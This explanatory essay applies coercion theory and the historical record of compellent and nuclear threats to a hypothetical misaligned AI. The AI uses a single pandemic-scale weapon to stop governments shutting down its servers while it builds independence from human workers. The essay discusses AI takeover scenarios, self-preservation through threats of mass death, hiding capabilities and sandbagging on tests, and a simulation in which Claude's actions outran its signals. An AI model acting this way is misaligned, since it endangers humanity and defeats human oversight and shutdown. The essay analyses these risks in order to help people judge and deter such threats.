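# Whether an AI with one devastating weapon could coerce humanity, and whether humanity could deter it

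## The scenario and the concepts needed to judge it

Coercion means getting someone to choose what you want by threatening harm, as kidnappers, striking workers and nuclear powers do. Much of the theory comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who studied during the Cold War how a country could get its way with weapons it hoped never to fire. The same theory applies to AI safety. Suppose a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, cannot conquer the world but has one weapon that could kill a large share of humanity, and uses it to demand concessions. People would then have to judge how seriously to take the threat and decide how to respond.

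In 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman argued, in an interview that Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that threatening to use a devastating weapon could protect a rogue AI while it grew stronger. To test this claim, we need a fairly exact description of the AI's position and some of Schelling's distinctions.

### What the AI has and what it lacks

*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, with which an AI could completely dominate the world, from a major strategic advantage, with which it could do catastrophic harm to human society but might still lose. The single-weapon AI has only a major strategic advantage, because it holds one weapon of mass harm, has no general military superiority, and still depends on electricity, chips and buildings that humans run.

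The AI would depend on people to operate and repair the power plants. It would also need them to replace its processors, which last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with a few key firms at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. An AI that depended on people in these ways would destroy itself if it killed everyone.

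Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, disagree about how long AIs will depend on people. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a population of AIs that could survive and grow without any people is plausibly five to ten years away. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she puts self-sufficiency at more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than their hardware, and that good enough software is coming. Lee's reasons are mostly about repair, durability and unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

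Cotra and Lee both expect a halfway stage to come sooner, in which an AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to do the work that robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because workers have to be where problems occur, such as at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. The number of workers needed limits how many people an AI could kill and still keep enough of them. Lee also doubts that people would accept this arrangement willingly, in which case the AI would have to coerce them.

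Killing many people would not make the AI ruler of the rest. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out that a disease fatal to 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The single-weapon AI lacks the last of these by definition. After using its weapon, it would face scattered survivors it could not govern and would have no one to run the power stations it depends on.

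### Brute force and coercion

Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains why. Brute force means taking what you want directly, without the other side's consent. It can seize, expel or exterminate, but it can't get anything that requires the other side's cooperation. A policeman can knock a man out by force alone, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman uses a painful hold that eases as long as the man walks. Schelling applied the same reasoning to the superpowers. The United States could destroy a large part of Russia, but it could occupy the country and use its economy only by threatening disaster to make Russians comply.

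Older armies usually had to win before they could do much harm to the enemy's population. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, and the single-weapon AI could likewise hurt people terribly without defeating an army. But it mostly wants work from people, which it can get only by coercion, so its weapon is worth more to it unused.

Coercion requires the victim to know what the threatener wants and to believe the assurance, stated or implied, that complying will prevent the harm. Someone who expects to die either way has no reason to comply. The two sides' interests must also overlap enough that some outcome satisfies the threatener and is better for the victim than the threatened harm. If the AI wants to end humanity by slower means, and people know it, no such bargain exists.

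### Why it is harder to compel than to deter

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, divided coercive threats by their purpose. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone change what they are doing or give something up. He illustrates the difference with two drivers. If I park my car across the road, I deter you from coming through, and any crash will be your decision. If you drive at me and threaten to ram me unless I move, the crash is still your decision, so I can wait for you to brake. To frighten me, you would have to be going too fast to stop while I still had time to move.

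The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows a deterrent threat giving way to a compellent one. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that some part of that warning was unclear or unconvincing, and the Soviet Union installed the missiles. It could then leave them there, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. The naval blockade he chose could not remove the missiles, but it put American ships in a position where they could wait and left the Soviet government about two days to decide whether its freighters would sail into them. Schelling considers it good fortune that Kennedy found a compellent threat with so many of the advantages of a deterrent one.

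Compellence is difficult partly because the threatener has to move first. A deterrer can set up its threat and wait, but a compeller must act or irrevocably commit itself to acting. Often the only convincing way to do this is to start inflicting harm and continue until the other side gives in, which requires harm that the threatener can bear and can stop. A single enormous weapon is badly suited to this. Schelling remarks that a threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is hard to believe until the bomb has gone off, when it is too late for the threat to be useful.

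Schelling illustrates a partial way around this problem with two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the small but real chance of capsizing may get the other to row. An AI could likewise try to create an ongoing risk of disaster, which it would share, instead of threatening certain disaster.

A compellent threat also needs a workable deadline. Without one the victim can put off complying forever, and if it is too short he cannot comply even if he wants to. The extent of the demand is also harder to make clear, since "stop where you are" is unambiguous but "go back" leaves open how far. The assurance that compliance will bring safety is harder to believe as well. Someone who stays behind a line and does not get shot sees the deterrer keeping its word every day. A compeller who says "retreat a mile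 and I won't ask for a second mile" can point only to a long record of honest dealing, which a newly revealed rogue AI would not have. Finally, complying with a compellent threat looks like giving in. The Soviet Union could always say it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not say it had been about to take its missiles home from Cuba anyway.

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collects the reasons later scholars have added to the list: giving in to a compellent threat may invite further demands, it wounds national pride, and people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Sechser is less sure about deadlines. Leaders rarely set explicit ones because they want to keep their options open, and he would rather test whether deadlines help than make them part of the definition of a compellent threat. That seems right, and the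 other reasons for expecting compellence to fail more often than deterrence should also be tested against the record of past threats.

### Shulman's claim and Patel's objection

Shulman's argument concerns an early bid for power by AIs, before people have built robot factories and automated armies that AIs could turn against them. At that stage, the AIs have subverted the software meant to control them and can refuse any order, but people can still physically destroy the servers. The AIs therefore need some hard power of their own, and Shulman suggests a pandemic weapon. If they could kill most of the people in the world, they would be in the position of a superpower under mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Governments that found their AIs misbehaving would ordinarily consider destroying the server farms,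 but Shulman expects them to hesitate once the AIs had shown that they could kill the overwhelming majority of each country's citizens. The AIs then demand that nobody interfere with them, perhaps promising to treat humanity well, and use the time to build robot infrastructure that can survive without people.

He claims only that the weapon would hold off many countermeasures and give the AI a large say in what happens next, not that it would give the AI control of the world on its own. In his fuller account, the AI combines the weapon with other sources of leverage, such as deals with separate countries.

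The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Shulman, objected that governments would surely see that the AI was making threats in order to take over, and would rather lose most of their population than lose power to it completely. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to go on, perhaps to compete and catch up, or to accept promises from the AI that might even be true. Since nobody could tell whether the promises were true, leaders would be strongly tempted to accept them.

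Shulman's reply answers the objection as Patel put it, because a leader who is unsure whether conceding means permanent defeat has a reason to stall. But Shulman also treats mass death as the certain result of refusing, when it would follow only if the weapon works and the AI uses it. An AI with a single weapon would destroy the workforce it depends on by using it. Conceding and refusing therefore both have uncertain outcomes, and the disagreement is about the odds of each.

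An AI would have a superpower's standing only if its weapon remained a danger after its server farms were destroyed. Schelling observes that two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, yet usually only the slower one dies. The threat of mutual destruction restrains both sides only when each can still retaliate after being struck first. Shulman calls large server farms a relative weakness early on because they are easy to identify, so he would expect a takeover to begin in secret if it could.

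### What "do not interfere with us" asks for

Shulman's AI makes a demand that sounds purely deterrent. Whether it is depends on what people were already doing when the AI made it.

Suppose the AI is running undisturbed and warns governments not to touch its servers. They can comply by doing nothing, without publicly surrendering, and the AI can simply wait. Now suppose engineers have already begun switching the servers off. The AI has to make them stop, and perhaps switch the servers back on. Schelling notes that a threat against something already under way has some of the character of compellence, especially in its timing, and the threatener may have to begin the harm to be believed.

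The two sides may disagree about whether a threat is meant to deter or compel. Sechser recounts a dispute among political scientists over American threats to China in the 1950s. Americans thought the threats deterred an attack on Taiwan, while China thought they forced it to accept the division of its territory. Similarly, a government would probably regard servers under a rogue AI's control as stolen property it was entitled to recover, while the AI would present its control of them as the status quo. Sechser classifies such threats by the actual situation when they are made. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other off. He counts these warnings as deterrent because each side had already acted and needed the other only to do nothing. By the same rule, an AI that quietly secured its position before revealing the weapon would be making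 a deterrent threat, which is the easier kind. If governments had already started shutting it down, it would have to compel them to stop, which is harder.

However, an AI that depends on a human-run grid has to demand more than "leave us alone." If people did nothing, the power would fail. The AI needs them to keep working, and within a few years it needs replacement chips. To build the infrastructure Shulman describes, it may well need materials and sites it does not yet have. By that point it is asking for cooperation, which Schelling calls inexact and open-ended, and it faces most of the problems of a compeller.

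"Interference" is also loosely defined, which lets people apply pressure without clearly crossing a line. In June 1945 French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended entirely on those supplies, so it left. Schelling argues that such slow pressure never presents the other side with a moment that plainly calls for a violent response. If chips arrived late and transformers went unrepaired, an AI would have to decide which delay justified starting a pandemic.

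The AI's chances therefore look best when it makes a narrow demand from a position it already holds, and they get worse as it asks for more. Shulman's claim is stronger on whether the AI could hold governments back from the server farms than on whether it could get years of supplies and construction out of them. Without those supplies and construction, the AI would continue to need people.

### The questions to answer

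Anyone who has to judge such a threat needs answers to the following, roughly in this order.

1. How often have threats of this kind worked between states, and does possession of a terrible weapon improve the odds?
2. What would giving in cost, compared with refusing? This is the argument between Patel and Shulman, with probabilities in place of certainties.
3. Does the weapon exist? The AI may offer a demonstration, meaning any act that shows its target that the weapon exists and works, or it may be bluffing.
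4. Would the AI use the weapon if people refused? That is the question of credibility, and the behaviour of existing AI systems that have held leverage over someone is part of the evidence.
5. Would giving in end the matter, or only pay for the next demand?
6. Who can concede on behalf of a humanity divided into rival governments and companies, and what happens if some of them refuse?
7. Should people adopt a no-concessions policy, a commitment made before any threat to refuse every demand of this kind?
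8. Could humanity threaten something back? Counter-deterrence here means a threat to destroy what the AI values, chiefly its data centers, and it depends on how vulnerable those really are and on whether the AI would mind losing them.

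## Starting from the record of past threats

No state has ever been in the AI's position, but past threats between states give a rough idea of how well the AI's threat might work. The most useful collection of cases is the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which the political scientist Sechser published in 2011. It contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001.

### How Sechser counted threats and successes

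An episode enters the dataset if one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, and threatened military force if it refused. The threat could be spoken or consist of troop movements that coincided with the demand. Sechser leaves out threats between countries already at war because he thinks these may work differently. He also leaves out threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He keeps threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, since the target could not be sure of that at the time. A threat with several demands counts once, but a threat against two countries counts twice.

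Sechser counts a threat as successful if the target voluntarily meets the threatener's main demands. Partial compliance does not count, and neither does winning by force afterwards. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the American threat failed, even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the threat of force had faded by then, so that counts as a failure too.

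By these rules, targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. For comparison, Sechser cites success rates of 59% and 50% from two studies of deterrent threats made to protect an ally. He calls the comparison tentative because the two kinds of threat arise in different kinds of crisis. The lower rate for compellent threats fits Schelling's view that compelling is harder than deterring, though the gap is smaller than one might expect from his reasoning.

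Powerful states also did worse than weak ones in this dataset, contrary to what one would expect. Threateners that spent more on their military than the target got full compliance 36.2% of the time (59 of 163), while those that spent less got it 59.6% of the time (28 of 47). Nuclear-armed states threatening states without nuclear weapons got full compliance in only 18.2% of episodes (6 of 33), compared with 45.8% of all other episodes (81 of 177).

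The largest gap in success rates was between threateners that made a show of force and those that did not. Those that mobilized troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded 50% of the time (81 of 162), against 12.5% (6 of 48) for the rest. This gap may overstate the effect of mobilizing, because the states that mobilize may be the ones that already intend to carry out their threats. But it does suggest that a threat without a visible show of force usually fails.

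*Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser's review of a book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, lists several of the many explanations scholars have offered for the poor record of strong states' threats. Strong states may ask for too much, or the target may fear that giving in will invite more demands. Sechser adds that a strong state's reluctance is often obvious. The United States had overwhelming military superiority over Libya in 2011, but President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops, and Muammar Qaddafi did not yield. A threatener gains little from being able to do enormous harm if its target can see that it doesn't want to bear the consequences.

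The same review shows how much these success rates depend on a few judgment calls. Chamberlain had found that American threats worked 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser disputed three of her eleven Cold War cases, which lowered the Cold War rate to 27%.

### The dispute over nuclear weapons

Sechser and a colleague, Matthew Fuhrmann, think nuclear weapons are bad tools for compelling anyone. In *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book on the subject, they argue that compellent threats are often about territory or captives, which a nuclear weapon can't seize. Using one may well destroy the city that the threatener wants. The threatener can still threaten to burn the target's capital as punishment, but carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A state making demands is seldom fighting for its own survival, so what it stands to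 gain is rarely worth those consequences. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they had reduced the argument to two conditions. Compellent threats work best when the threatener could credibly seize the thing in dispute, and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help threats succeed, using Sechser's dataset and a stricter definition of success that requires full compliance without any use of force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and other states 32%. After they adjusted for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and several other factors, the predicted rates were 29% and 41%. That difference is too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, so they conclude only that the weapons don't help.

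Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in the same January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, according to CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a January 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, summarizes his study and an earlier one by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal. Beardsley and Asal looked at 36 international crises involving at least one nuclear-armed state and found that a state was more likely to prevail if it alone had nuclear weapons. This advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. Kroenig looked at 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them tended to win. The reasoning behind both studies is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

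The two camps are partly measuring different things. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig use a database that records who won each crisis, but Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of those crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew to the Congo in American aircraft and rescued hostages from rebels. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviet Union had denounced the operation. It also counts wars won after a threat had failed, such as the one over Kuwait, as victories. Sechser and Fuhrmann measure whether the threat itself worked, which is more relevant to the single-weapon AI because it has no army to win such wars.

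But their figures have a similar weakness, because they too mostly cover threats that didn't involve nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser find a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 cases in which a nuclear-armed state made a compellent threat. For example, the United States made no nuclear threat when it demanded that North Korea release the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968. The 18.2% figure therefore describes how nuclear-armed countries fare when they make mostly conventional threats. An AI with one weapon of mass harm would have nothing else to threaten with, so the closest precedents are the cases in which a state backed a demand with a nuclear threat.

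### The ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser looked for demands that a target change something, backed by an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refused. They found only ten such threats, in nine crises since 1945, and judged three of them successful.

They also sorted the threats by whether the target could have seen them coming. On the "selection" route, the quarrel escalated step by step, and the target could have backed out before the nuclear threat came. On the "surprise" route, the target either did not know about the weapon or had not thought it relevant, so it had no chance to back out because of the weapon before the threat was made.

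| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Route | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal | Surprise | No (they withdrew for other reasons) |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
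| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Selection | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No (Egypt dropped it for other reasons) |
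| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorist groups | Selection | No |

### Why the route changes the success rate

An invented example shows why it matters whether the target could back out. Suppose a country has 100 disputes. The opponent cares only a little about the issue in 70 of them and a great deal in the other 30.

Without nuclear weapons, the country gets 20 of the 70 half-hearted opponents to back down early. It threatens the remaining 80, and 33 give in: 30 half-hearted ones and 3 committed ones.

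If the country instead has nuclear weapons that everyone knows about, all 70 half-hearted opponents back down before it has to threaten them. It threatens only the 30 committed ones, and 6 of them give in.

Finally, suppose it has the same weapons but keeps them secret until it makes its threat. In the early stages it looks like a country without them, so only 20 opponents back down. It then threatens the remaining 50 half-hearted opponents, who all give in, and 30 committed ones, of whom 6 give in.

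| | Back down early | Receive a threat | Give in to it | Success rate of threats | Disputes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 20 | 80 | 33 | 41% | 53 |
| Known nuclear weapons | 70 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 76 |
| Secret nuclear weapons | 20 | 80 | 56 | 70% | 76 |

Known weapons help the country win 23 more disputes but halve the success rate of its threats, because the opponents most willing to give in do so before it makes a threat. This selection effect would lead a historian who counted only threats to conclude that nuclear weapons were useless or worse. Secret weapons help the country win just as many disputes, but those wins appear in the record of threats.

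Researchers dispute whether anything like this explains the real figures. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states don't seem to pick harder fights. Only 51% of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% of other states' demands. A statistical model that estimated both when states make threats and when those threats succeed gave much the same answer as before. Downes and Glaser reply that this work does not address selection in the few crises with real nuclear threats. Their own claim is more modest than my example might suggest. They expect the opponents who remain to be fairly evenly matched, so the result depends on what each side signals during the crisis.

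Research on rival states gives some support to the idea that threats are more common when the outcome is in doubt. *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats* (Atkinson, Jackson and Williford, 2021), which uses Sechser's dataset, found that rivals are most likely to threaten each other when they are unsure how much the other side is still willing to bear, for instance after a change of leader. If both sides already know who would give way, there is less reason to make a threat.

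Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because governments may not make threats they expect to be refused. An AI about to lose its servers might make a threat that a government with other options would have thought hopeless.

### The three successes

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. President Truman then warned Japan to expect "a rain of ruin from the air" if it did not surrender. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days later, and Japan accepted the Allied terms on August 15. Downes and Glaser call this the clearest case of surprise, because Japan's leaders had not known the bomb existed. After Hiroshima, most of the cabinet believed more bombs might follow, but it stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. The Soviet Union had also invaded Manchuria on the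 day of the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still disagree about which shock mattered more. This is the only threat that won a total surrender, and it did so after two atomic bombings, a Soviet invasion, and more than three years of war.

The Cuban missile crisis has elements of both routes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected to finish installing his missiles before the Americans noticed, so he did not think he was entering a nuclear crisis. After discovering them, the United States prepared to invade Cuba and raised its nuclear forces to their second-highest level of alert. News of that alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. He had already concluded that an invasion was coming and that it would lead to nuclear war. In return for the withdrawal, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American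 missiles from Turkey, which is why Downes and Glaser say that both leaders were compelled to make concessions.

The third success came out of a border dispute. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviet Union wanted China to return to border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China still refused. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on those facilities. The director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries, which alarmed Chinese leaders. They ordered evacuations from big cities, had residents dig shelters, and in October agreed to talks without conditions.

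China then made few concessions in the talks, and Sechser and Fuhrmann call the Soviet success feeble. Downes and Glaser answer that the Soviet Union had demanded only talks, and got them. The case is more worrying because the threat may have been empty, and a target can give in to a threat that the other side never meant to carry out. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich 2026) cites a detailed study of the crisis by Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike.

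Several of the failed threats had obvious faults. Khrushchev kept extending his own deadlines over Berlin. In October 1969, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to get the Soviet Union to pressure North Vietnam, but he did not connect the alert to a demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess its purpose. During the Suez crisis, the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France with rockets although it lacked the nuclear capability to strike them. American economic pressure made Britain and France stop their attack on Egypt.

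Counting Cuba as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats worked, compared with one of the other six. Downes and Glaser expect this pattern, but with so few cases it could easily be chance. The overall success rate of 30% is also very uncertain. If these ten threats were a random sample, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 65%. The published version of the study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026), keeps the distinction between the two routes.

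### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Sechser's data end before the war in Ukraine. The American broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks only one of them was serious. Most of the others were reminders of Russia's nuclear strength or gestures that didn't change the readiness of its nuclear forces. For a threat to be credible, he expects a clear demand from a leader who can order a launch, physical preparations, and circumstances dire enough to explain the threat.

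He thinks that happened once, in September and October 2022, when Russian troops were retreating around Kharkiv and Kherson. President Putin said Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory, and that this was not a bluff. American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Biden there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt.

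The less serious threats may still have had an effect. *For as Long as It Works* (Idarand, 2025) argues that they partly served their purpose, because Western governments set red lines for themselves and hesitated over how much help to give Ukraine. *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness* (Blank, 2025) also considers them a partial success. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that they held back American military support under Biden but had backfired by late October 2025, when they failed to intimidate President Trump. All three assessments depend on what governments would have done without the threats, which is hard to check.

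An analysis from the Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) suggests that vague threats can work by making nuclear use impossible to rule out, even if it never looks likely. In February 2022, Putin ordered his nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty". The phrase sounded alarming, but outsiders could learn little from it about what those forces were doing.

These writers describe a mainly deterrent effect. Western governments gave Ukraine less help than they might have, while Ukraine, the country Russia was trying to subdue, kept fighting. An AI that wanted governments to stay away from its servers might deter them in a similar way with vague warnings, at least until people had ignored a few without consequence.

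### How closely an AI would fit these cases

An AI that revealed a hidden weapon would be relying on surprise. People would have built its data centers and come to depend on them without weighing the danger, much as Japan fought on without knowing about the atomic bomb. The governments least willing to resist would not have backed out beforehand, so they would face the threat too. The surprise would be smaller if governments had already planned for such a threat.

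Suez is a closer match in one respect, because the Soviet Union had stayed out of that quarrel until it sent its threats, so Britain and France had no earlier conduct in the dispute by which to judge its resolve. People would be in the same position with an AI that had seemed cooperative until it made its demand. Downes and Glaser think that in such cases every factor in their theory matters: how much harm each side can do, how exposed the threatener is to retaliation, how much it cares, whether it cares more than the target, whether any taboo restrains it, and whether it has a conventional alternative.

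Several of these favour the AI. It may be fighting for its survival, it has no army it could use instead to get what it wants, and nobody could count on a taboo to hold it back. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that nuclear threats might coerce if the threatener's conventional forces were too weak and the stakes were extremely high. They dismiss this combination as exceedingly rare among real states, but it describes the single-weapon AI rather well.

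Other factors favour the people the AI threatens. They could retaliate against the data centers, and they may care about the outcome as much as the AI does if they think conceding means losing control for good. Of the three successful threats, only the one against Japan demanded anything so large. China agreed to hold talks, and Khrushchev gave up missiles in exchange for promises.

Some features of the AI case have no precedent. When the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, it didn't need Chinese workers to keep its power stations running, whereas the AI would be threatening to kill the people who maintain its own. After Hiroshima, the United States could threaten to destroy one more city at a time, but an AI whose weapon is an unstoppable pandemic couldn't use a small part of it and hold back the rest. The Soviet threat became believable partly because other governments heard about it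 and passed it on, but an AI that threatened everyone would have no third party to do this. Every threatener in Sechser's dataset was a state, with a past that its target could examine.

The record supports a starting estimate of about 30%, within a range of about 20% to 50%, for the chance that people would meet a demand to change something important. The low end is close to the success rate of threats by nuclear-armed states against states without nuclear weapons. The high end is the success rate of surprise nuclear threats, and also of threats made with a show of force. For a narrower demand to be left alone, 50% to 60% is a reasonable starting range, based on the studies of deterrence that Sechser cites, though those studies concern states protecting their allies.

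Both ranges are for a single demand and apply only if people believe the weapon is real. States could usually assume that whoever threatened them had an army. People facing an AI would have to find out whether its weapon existed, and the more they doubted it, the lower the estimates should be.

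## Comparing the cost of giving in with the cost of refusing

The record of past threats suggests how often targets give in, but whether people should give in depends on what they would lose by conceding and what they would probably lose by refusing. To compare these losses, political scientists use a bargaining model they developed to explain why wars happen.

### Why a deal better than fighting normally exists

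Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in.

In his example, two sides can divide $100 by agreement or fight over it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus the $20), so any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting. These splits span a range of $40, the sum of the two sides' costs. More generally, if costs are expressed as shares of the prize, a side with probability p of winning will accept any share above p minus its own cost of fighting. Its opponent will concede any share below p plus the opponent's own cost. The gap between these two limits is the bargaining range, and it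 exists whenever fighting costs something.

A devastating weapon can shift the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, even if it doesn't change either side's chance of winning. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning it all in a fight, and the weapon raises humanity's cost of fighting from $20 to $40. Fighting is now worth only $10 to humanity, so the AI can demand almost $90, up from almost $70.

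A deal can be better than fighting and still be bad for people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. A threat can reduce that to less than people had before the AI existed.

Some disputes, such as who should sit on a throne, seem to allow no compromise. Fearon thinks these are rarer than they look, because the sides can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006) argues that the real problem in these disputes is that the sides can't commit themselves to a deal. A dispute over who controls the future fits Powell's argument, because people and an AI could think of many ways to share control but might not trust each other to keep to any of them.

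### How the two sides can miss the deal

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't. If both sides in his example were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

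Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan to Russia would have spoiled it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

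In Fearon's model, a statement doesn't change what the other side does if the speaker loses nothing by making it. An AI might announce that it would rather kill billions of people than be shut down, but a bluffing AI would say the same. A threatener that doesn't know how much its target will bear may also deliberately risk asking for too much. A bigger demand brings a bigger gain if accepted but is more likely to be refused, and when the threatener would lose little in a conflict, its best demand carries some risk of war. An AI that needs human workers would lose a lot in a conflict, so it should ask for less than one that doesn't.

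Fearon's other reason is that one side may be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Losing them would have harmed Finland much less than a war, but its government refused because it feared he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. When the thing demanded is a source of power, giving it up weakens the target in every later dispute.

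### Why people and AIs might misjudge each other

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this model to AIs with roughly human-level power that can reason strategically and whose goals conflict with humanity's. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks war between them and humanity is a serious risk even if both sides act rationally. The AIs would probably keep getting stronger, which would make their promises hard to trust. The two sides would also be unusually likely to misjudge each other's strength, and they would share few of the customary limits that keep human wars from escalating.

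Developers measure AIs with benchmarks, but a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate in any obvious way into a chance of winning a war. People and AIs also have no history of fighting each other, as human enemies often do. They might fight over data and networks instead of territory, and a weapon that kills people may do nothing to a machine. Goldstein adds that researchers have little insight into how AIs will pursue their goals, and that AIs often behave unpredictably in new situations and can make decisions far faster than people.

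All this makes the odds hard to estimate, but two sides can be equally unsure of the odds and still agree on them. Goldstein accepts this and gives three reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently. Leaders who think of AIs as obedient tools may be overconfident and never consider bargaining with one. And bluffing may have more effect than usual, because people are so uncertain about what AIs can do.

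The point about bluffing seems the strongest for the single-weapon AI. The AI knows whether it has a weapon and people don't, so they could give in when there is no weapon or refuse when there is one. The idea that AIs would analyse evidence very differently from people is more speculative, since they learn so much from human writing. Overconfidence could be a real problem if the AI had been hiding its abilities. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, even a well-intentioned one may have reason to do badly on tests.

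People could misjudge an AI's resolve as well as its strength. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low. In the middle range of escalation, however, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time.

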